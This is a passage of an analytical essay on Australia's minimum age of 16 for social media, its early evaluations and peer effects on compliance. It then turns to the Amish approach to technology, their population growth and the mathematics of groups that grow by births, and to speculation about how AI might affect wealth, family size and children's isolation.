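AI might weaken the trap. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out that AI-generated content could make platforms depend less on who else uses them. People wouldn't lose touch with friends by quitting a feed that AI makes only for them, or an AI companion that only they talk to. Quitting alone would then be easier, and quitting together would have less of an advantage. People would stay mainly because they enjoyed it or could not stop, so differences in self-control would matter more than they do on Instagram.

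### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. The law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube, according to *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Messaging services and online games are exempt. BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a University of Chicago research brief, notes that parents cannot give their children permission to keep an account.

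Children and parents who ignore the age limit face no penalty. Companies could initially be fined up to A$49.5 million, and in June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that more than five million accounts of under-16s had been closed by then. The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of success because one child can have several. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People* estimated that the law would affect about 1.2 million young people, so roughly four accounts were closed for each of them.

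The number of children who stopped using social media was far smaller. eSafety surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Children can watch videos on several of these platforms without logging in, which the law does not forbid.

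Most children who kept their accounts did not need to trick the platforms. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said that a platform had estimated their age wrongly. About 37% had given their age as 16 or over.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) found much the same among 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms after three months, although about two-thirds had encountered an age check. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's, according to Xinhua's report on the study, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. The oldest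 group was exempt, so the law may have prevented a similar rise among younger teenagers. But habits change with age, and a sample of 408 is too small to show much about each group.

### Why adherence fell

Low initial compliance with Australia's law helps explain why compliance then fell. In *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) surveyed Australian teenagers four months after the law took effect. The sample was roughly 2,000, according to ECONtribute's policy brief on the research, *Why Bans Fail* (2026). About 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were staying off the restricted platforms. Teenagers said two out of three of their peers would have to stay off before they would, and they saw those who complied as less popular. Two months later, the share staying off had fallen to about 5%.

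A simple model shows how this can happen. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of teenagers willing to stay off social media when a share *x* of their peers does. If *x* is 25% but *F*(*x*) is only 15%, some teenagers will come back. When the share reaches 15%, even fewer are willing to stay off, so it keeps falling until only a small group remains. If strict enforcement first pushed the share high enough, the same process could work in the other direction, with each teenager who left making it easier for the next to leave.

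Australia's results therefore show the effects of a minority leaving social media, which is close to leaving alone, and not yet the effects of nearly everyone leaving. Attitudes showed some early signs of change. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who said most kids their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. But eSafety collected these answers before Bursztyn and colleagues found that adherence had collapsed.

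### What the law has done for children so far

Most children told eSafety that their well-being, offline activities and problems with online use had changed little or not at all. About 65% thought the law had not affected them. This is weak evidence about what an effective age limit would do, because the share of children using restricted platforms fell by only 4.4 percentage points. If each child who stopped had gained 0.1 standard deviations in well-being, the average across all children would have risen by about 0.004 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of 803 to detect.

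Some children moved to other services, as adults did when they left Facebook. They used messaging platforms and video games more often, and the share using Pinterest rose from 17% to 22%. The share of parents who did not know their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23% to 33%. A child who hides an account may find it harder to ask for help when something goes wrong.

AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use* (2026) reports on an Adelaide University study that linked moderate use to better well-being than either heavy use or none. The finding is a fair warning to a parent who plans to keep one child off social media while all her friends are on it. It is less relevant to a law that keeps her friends off too, because part of the harm from having no account may come from being the only one without one.

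The government has responded by trying to enforce the law more strictly. Besides the higher fines, it announced new powers to demand evidence of what companies have done to keep children out. Hutchinson (2026), in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, cited a Bloomberg report in October that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. On November 3, Australia's highest court heard challenges to the law (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). eSafety scheduled its next large survey for November and December 2026, which should provide evidence on a full year of the law. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are pursuing similar laws.

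### Whether a law could narrow the class gap

An age limit covers every child, however rich or strict the parents are, so in principle it helps most where parents would not have set limits themselves. Suppose that 40% of children in rich families and 10% in poor families would stay off social media without a law. If a law kept 90% of both groups off, it would close that 30-point gap. If it raised each share by five points, the gap would still be 30 points. The Australian law's effect has so far been much closer to the second case.

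A weak law could widen the gap between rich and poor families. When platforms fail to check ages, the job falls to parents, and those with more time and technical knowledge can do it better. There is no direct evidence yet on whether this has happened in Australia. eSafety's first evaluation compares boys with girls and younger children with older ones, but not rich families with poor ones. The groups eSafety may study later include First Nations children, children with disabilities and children in remote areas, but its list does not mention income.

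Phone restrictions in schools may be a better way to reach children from every background, because teachers can see whether pupils comply. By May 2026, at least 37 US states and Washington, D.C. had adopted laws or policies restricting phones in schools. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cite several studies in which such restrictions improved pupils' well-being or academic performance. But the restrictions don't apply in the evening, when a child with an attentive parent or a paid activity still has an advantage.

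Both measures also stop applying before most people start earning and saving. An adult's self-control affects her wealth for decades, and no democracy is likely to ban adults from using Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggest that governments could require apps to offer better time limits, or to turn on a default limit that users can change. Disciplined people would gain little from a default limit, because they can already stop. It could do more for people who would never look for a time limit in the settings, although those with the least self-control might be the first to turn it off.

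## The Amish, a community that limits technology and grows by births

The Amish are a Christian group, mostly of Swiss and German descent, who travel by horse and buggy and live mainly in the rural United States. Each church sets rules for all its members, so an Amish adult does not have to choose her own screen-time limit. The Amish reject television and social media, have large families and keep most of their children in the church. Few groups more closely match the people who would win under the second forecast.

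### How an Amish church decides

Each Amish congregation has its own rules, mostly unwritten, which members call the *Ordnung*. According to *Regulations*, published by the Young Center, a research center at Elizabethtown College, the Old Order Amish may not own cars, televisions or personal computers, and they may not take electricity from the public grid, attend high school or join the military. Members promise to obey the *Ordnung* when they are baptized as young adults, and the church can excommunicate those who break that promise.

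Members review the rules twice a year, before communion. Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote, the historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), though a bishop can delay a change or ignore one that is already spreading. Much of the deciding happens between reviews. Someone tries a new device, the neighbors talk about it, and after months or years the church accepts it or asks the person to give it up. A minister quoted by Peaceful Societies, a University of North Carolina website, said his church tries to work out how an invention or new habit would affect its members as a group.

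Amish churches often let members use things they aren't allowed to own. A man can hire a driver but not buy a car, so he depends on someone else for every long trip. The rules are strictest in schools, looser at home and loosest at distant work sites. One man Nolt interviewed holds patents and runs a shop full of modern machine tools, but refuses to have a cell phone.

An Amish church can reverse its decision about a technology, as happened with the telephone. In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones at home. Gossip over the lines caused quarrels, and in 1910 the families agreed to disconnect their phones. They still needed to make calls, so they later put shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Some Amish shops still advertise a half-hour each morning when the owner will be at an outdoor phone. Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI*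 (2024) reports that some communities have tried mobile phones that stay in the buggy.

In another case, a settlement redesigned the phone. Lindsay Ems, who spent three years studying Amish communities, describes the case in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*. About 100 construction crews left the settlement each day and needed to make calls. Many members had bought cell phones, but ministers feared that private texts would encourage affairs and that smartphones would bring pornography. The settlement's "black-box phone" is a landline phone attached to a box that connects it to the cellular network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry and cannot send texts or open websites. The whole crew shares it, so other people hear the calls.

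These arrangements take time and money. A furniture maker whom Ems met receives his customers' emails by fax, which is slower than using the internet. The burden is greater for people who want a different life. Ems mentions short schooling, limited medicine, strict gender roles and the shunning of excommunicated members, which can be devastating. In return, the Amish keep a community where neighbors see and need one another. They also avoid the trap that kept American students on TikTok, because people don't miss out by skipping an app that none of their friends use.

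Some Amish people break these rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned cell phones although their churches forbade it, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Some Amish groups in Ohio have embraced ChatGPT, according to ponder's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*. A church that bans television but uses a chatbot for its paperwork would be opting out of engagement-driven life while still using AI for work.

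*Why We Need Amistics for AI* (Brian Boyd, *The New Atlantis*, 2024) argues that other communities should also choose deliberately which technologies to adopt. "Amistics" is the novelist Neal Stephenson's word for a culture's choices of this kind. Boyd points out that a group must first agree on what kind of life it wants. Parents who sign a pledge about phones may agree on little else, and they can drop it without losing their family and friends. An Amish member who leaves after baptism risks losing both, which probably makes the rules more effective but also makes them harsher.

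### Family size, wealth and public support

The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in the United States and Canada in June 2026, 10,245 more than a year earlier. That is about one-eighth of 1% of the American population. The average Amish family has at least five children, and at least 85% of the children join the church as adults.

The demographer Cory Anderson has studied records covering roughly 90% of the Amish. He said in an interview with Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average, compared with 1.5 for American women generally. Stone and Anderson also found an average of just over six using a separate government survey. Converts add almost nothing to Amish population growth, since Anderson found only 154 in 70 or 80 years.

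The evidence on wealth is much weaker, and no reliable survey of Amish household wealth appears to exist. Business writers often repeat that more than 90% of Amish firms survive their first five years, compared with about half of American small businesses. That claim comes from fieldwork in a few settlements, and survival is a poor measure of how rich the owners are. A workshop with family labor, few debts and modest living costs can stay open for decades on an income that would lead another owner to close.

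Large families also make it hard to stay rich. If every couple has six children who all marry within the community, each household produces three new ones. The parents' wealth must then triple in a generation to leave their children as well off as they were. Over 29 years, that requires growth of almost 4% a year after all spending, whereas a family with two children needs no growth. The Amish as a group could therefore save a great deal and own more land every year while each household stayed about as rich as before.

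Ultra-Orthodox Jews have also kept large families throughout the past century. In Israel, where they are about a seventh of the population, ultra-Orthodox women have more than six children on average. However, only a little over half of the men have jobs, because many study religious texts full time. Their families rely on the women's wages and on public money, including stipends and child allowances. The Amish mostly support themselves and pay for the care of their own sick and elderly members, so welfare cuts would hurt the ultra-Orthodox much more. But the ultra-Orthodox live mainly in cities, which shows that a group can have large families without farmland.

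### Eight doublings to 100 million

The Young Center says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, it would grow from 400,000 to 102.4 million in 160 years, or eight doublings. This is the simplest argument that people who opt out will come out ahead, and it doesn't depend on anyone else changing their behavior.

Growth may already be slowing. The Amish population rose from 177,910 in 2000 to 410,955 in 2025, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025), so it doubled about every 21 years. It grew only 2.5% in the latest year, and at that rate doubling takes 28 years and eight doublings would take about 225. But one year's figure is unreliable. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) notes that the estimate for the settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, fell slightly although the settlement gained ten congregations, and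 suggests that the counting method may be part of the reason.

Over longer periods, growth depends on how many children women have and how many of those children stay in the community. The table assumes that half of all children are girls, that they all survive, and that mothers give birth at 29 on average.

| Children per woman | Share who stay | Years to double | Years for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
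| 6.1 | 85% | 21 | 169 |
| 6.1 | 60% | 33 | 266 |
| 4 | 85% | 38 | 303 |
| 3 | 85% | 83 | 662 |
| 4 | 50% | No growth | Never |

The first row matches the growth since 2000. If the birth rate fell to three children per woman, still twice the American average, the Amish would reach a hundred million about five centuries later. Growth would take time to slow, because half of the Amish are under about 20 and most of them have yet to start families.

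Fertility could fall as the Amish leave farming. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* describes a study of people who speak Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish. Those who lived on farms without phones showed no sign of limiting births, even after 35. The whole group, which included people with phones and other jobs, showed modest signs of doing so in their late thirties. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors' social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, found that family size in Holmes County varies with neighbors' attitudes. If couples copy their neighbors, large families can persist, but a new preference for small ones could also spread quickly.

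High land prices already push families out of Lancaster County and into other states. They can still find room elsewhere, and the Young Center counted 43 new settlements in the latest year. But a hundred million Amish would form some 19 million households at the present average of about five people each. If each household had a 50-acre farm, they would need more than the country's roughly 880 million acres of farmland. Most would have to work in trades, as many Amish already do, and might then have fewer children.

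Whole congregations can also leave the Amish. Several new factions have recently formed in Lancaster County, some much less strict than others. If one adopted cars, the Young Center would stop counting its members, because it includes only groups that use horses and buggies. Those members might still be religious, have big families and avoid social media, so the official count could fall without a matching loss for the wider group that the forecast is about.

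### Miller's argument and its critics

Geoffrey Miller predicted this kind of inheritance in a 2006 essay, arguing that people born with more self-control would leave more descendants. He expected the survivors to dread virtual entertainment, drugs and contraception, and to value hard work and raising children.

The Amish fit the prediction better than the explanation, because their way of life depends on shared rules rather than individual self-control, which they do not trust. In 2014, parents in Lancaster County asked an Amish businessman to talk to teenagers about smartphones. Nolt reports that he told them people cannot consistently make good choices on their own, and that a private screen hides their choices from everyone who could help. If he is right, people with ordinary self-control can do well in a strict community, and even very disciplined people who lack one may leave no descendants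 who share their habits.

Most religious conservatives are not growing like the Amish. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, found that American women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s, whether or not they were religious. Births also fell in all but two of 48 mostly poorer countries, and in each of 16 groups they compared within India. A group that has more children than others can still stop growing if its own families keep getting smaller.

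Their main argument is mathematical. Suppose that women in a high-fertility group have *F* daughters each, that a share *p* of those daughters keep the group's habits, and that nobody joins from outside. The group grows only if

*p* × *F* > 1.

If women in a group have 1.2 daughters on average and 80% of those daughters stay, each woman has 0.96 daughters who stay, so the group shrinks even though its families are large enough to replace themselves. Arenberg and colleagues then give an example in which some outsiders join. Women outside the group have 0.33 daughters on average, and a quarter of those daughters adopt the high-fertility way of life. The total population still shrinks by a little over 1% per generation.

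The Amish easily pass this test. With about three daughters per woman and 85% staying, *p* × *F* is roughly 2.6. They would keep growing even if half of their children left, as long as women still had six children each. Arenberg and colleagues show that children's resemblance to their parents does not guarantee endless growth, but they do not show that Amish growth must stop.

*Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, using a model in which parents invest in passing on their culture. In the model, groups that have many children and lose few members become a larger share of the population, and eventually the total population grows. In its worldwide simulation of ten generations, Muslims become the largest religious group. Ten generations is nearly three centuries, and few statistics about families have stayed stable for that long. The two models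 differ mainly on whether some groups will maintain their birth rates and retain their children as members.

A group can also increase its share of the population without growing. If it stayed at 400,000 people while everyone else averaged 1.5 children per couple, its share would rise by a third each generation. Whether a group comes out ahead through births therefore depends on whether the goal is a large population or just a larger share of a small one.

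### The exchange between Imas and Trammell

In the June 2026 interview, Alex Imas responded to Patel's scenario of firms competing for growth by saying that evolution might also strengthen people's desire for one another. He imagined one type of person who is content with an AI therapist or friend if it is good enough, and another who feels something close to moral disgust at handing such relationships to a machine. Imas thought it was clear that the second type would be the one to find partners and have children.

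Patel replied that it depended on how people reproduced. Imas conceded this and said he was "not making a prediction". But he cited the geneticist David Reich's view that natural selection is still acting strongly on humans. If so, a generation that became indifferent to human company might have descendants who wanted it more than people do today.

Phil Trammell then distinguished a taste for human services from an endless desire for capital, two things that are easy to confuse. Suppose two equally rich people tire of robots and machine-made goods at the same rate, but one also enjoys seeing a human therapist. That preference alone gives neither a reason to save more. Now suppose one person never has enough capital, perhaps because he wants to explore the universe or expand his mind. He will save more and eventually own most of the wealth. Since he spends almost nothing on human services,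 nearly all the income in the economy will go to owners of capital.

Imas objected that people rarely want wealth for its own sake. The great industrialists also wanted admiration, and they spent much of their money on libraries and other gifts. He added that if people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, returns on investment would fall, and the rich would have less reason to save. Patel and Trammell answered that a few people who kept accumulating could still dominate the economy. Trammell said that people who want to accumulate forever already exist, but their heirs or foundations have so far spent the money. Others, he said, might accumulate wealth to gain political or religious influence, which rivals want too, or to fund the creation of vast numbers of happy beings. Imas said he had no answer to the claim that a few such people could dominate the economy.

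Imas and Trammell can both be right, because Imas was talking about who has children and Trammell about who owns capital. People who insist on human company could become the majority through the process Imas described and still end up with almost none of the wealth through the one Trammell described. Trammell's argument depends on the model of patient investors in a fully automated economy, while Imas's requires only that differences in family size pass from parents to children.

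Both processes are slow. Suppose that 10% of people insist on human company and have 2.5 children each, that the rest have 1.5, and that every child shares its parents' preference. The first group would need about 125 years to become half the population. The Amish are growing faster but start from far fewer people. If birth rates among the Amish and other Americans stayed at current levels and there were no immigration, the two populations would be equal in about 156 years, at roughly 70 million each. By comparison, a family that saves 90% of a 10% return needs 173 years to overtake one that starts a thousand times richer and saves half of the same return.

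Imas's evidence is also indirect. Most people in rich countries today grew up with human company and still have few children, so wanting friends and partners does not by itself produce large families. The Amish have large families partly because they oppose birth control and marry at around 21. People who refuse AI partners but have only one child, late in life, do little to support Imas's case.

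Very long lives would most help people who accumulate wealth. An owner who never died would not need children or a reliable heir, and Imas agreed that living forever would change his account. A growing community could still outnumber such owners, but if it refused life-extending treatment, its members would keep dying at around 81, the present Amish life expectancy, and dividing their property among their children. Outnumbered owners might also limit the vote to people alive before some date, since otherwise power would go to whoever had the most descendants.

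### Courts, soldiers and customers

The Amish can keep their children out of high school because of a 1972 US Supreme Court ruling, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Wisconsin required school until age 16 and had fined three fathers $5 each for withdrawing their children after eighth grade. The Court ruled that punishing the fathers violated their religious freedom. It accepted that high school would endanger the Amish way of life. It also accepted that Amish children learned to support themselves without high school, so a group that relied on welfare might have had a weaker case.

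The Court was less willing to grant an exemption that affected public revenue. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), it ruled that an Amish employer had to pay Social Security taxes for his workers despite his religious objections. Congress later exempted many Amish employers, so this protection also depended on people outside the community.

Growth could make such exemptions harder to keep. When Israel was founded in 1948, its government excused about 400 ultra-Orthodox students from military service. By 2024 the number had passed 60,000, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to start drafting them. A state can easily excuse a few hundred people from a duty, but a larger group is harder to do without, and those who still have to serve resent the exemption more.

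The Amish refuse to fight, so they also depend on other people's soldiers. A government with robot soldiers would not need to draft the Amish, but like the rulers who can live on oil money, it would have less reason to care what they wanted. Seventy million Amish voters could protect themselves while elections still counted, but as pacifists they could do very little against a ruler who ignored elections.

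Amish businesses also need outside customers. Many sell furniture or build houses for people who earn wages elsewhere. If AI and robots could make furniture and houses more cheaply, the Amish would have to rely on buyers who wanted something handmade. Imas's art-print experiment suggests that such buyers exist, but that they pay less when the same thing is common. Any premium that handmade tables fetch would therefore probably shrink if they came from millions of workshops instead of a few thousand.

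Amish families with land and horses have an advantage over most wage earners because they can grow much of their own food, but they must still pay property taxes in money. If a farm is worth $1 million and the tax is 1%, the family has to earn $10,000 a year from outsiders to keep it. Rising land prices would increase that bill and make it harder to buy farms for the children. So even with many descendants, the Amish would be subject to decisions made by courts, armies and investors.

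### Children who could never leave

AI could make separation from the outside world far more complete than it is among the Amish. Parents would have more to fear, because feeds would get better at capturing attention and cheap AI labor would make it worthwhile to study and manipulate ordinary people individually. Isolation would also be easier, because parents could have AI write thousands of novels that fit their beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives.

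Children raised in isolated communities currently struggle to find good jobs because they lack ordinary qualifications and contacts. If machines did the work and everyone received an income, much of this disadvantage would disappear. In an extreme case, a group of Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 might still be teaching that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old. If the elders never died, no younger generation would take over and relax the rules.

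Many people care more about keeping a belief than about testing it, so they may not correct their mistakes as optimists expect, even with enough time and good arguments. If one AI system told them that their faith was unfounded, they could switch to another that agreed with them. This argument seems right about some parents, but it assumes that companies or open-weight developers would supply such systems and that governments would let parents use them on children.

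Sealing children off from the outside world would make little difference to Amish growth. Raising the share who stay from 85% to 98% would shorten the doubling time only from 21 years to about 18. It would matter much more to religious groups with families of ordinary size. In an example from Arenberg and colleagues, a group with 1.2 daughters per woman shrinks when 80% of them stay, but it would grow by almost 18% per generation if 98% stayed. AI could therefore remove one of the main obstacles to growing by births, but children would have less freedom to choose whether to stay.

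Justice William Douglas raised this problem in *Yoder*, objecting that the Court had considered the parents' wishes without asking all of the children, one of whom might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. An Amish teenager can at least see how her neighbors live, and she decides as a young adult whether to be baptized. A child whose AI tutor hid every other way of life could not make that decision, because she would not know what she was giving up.
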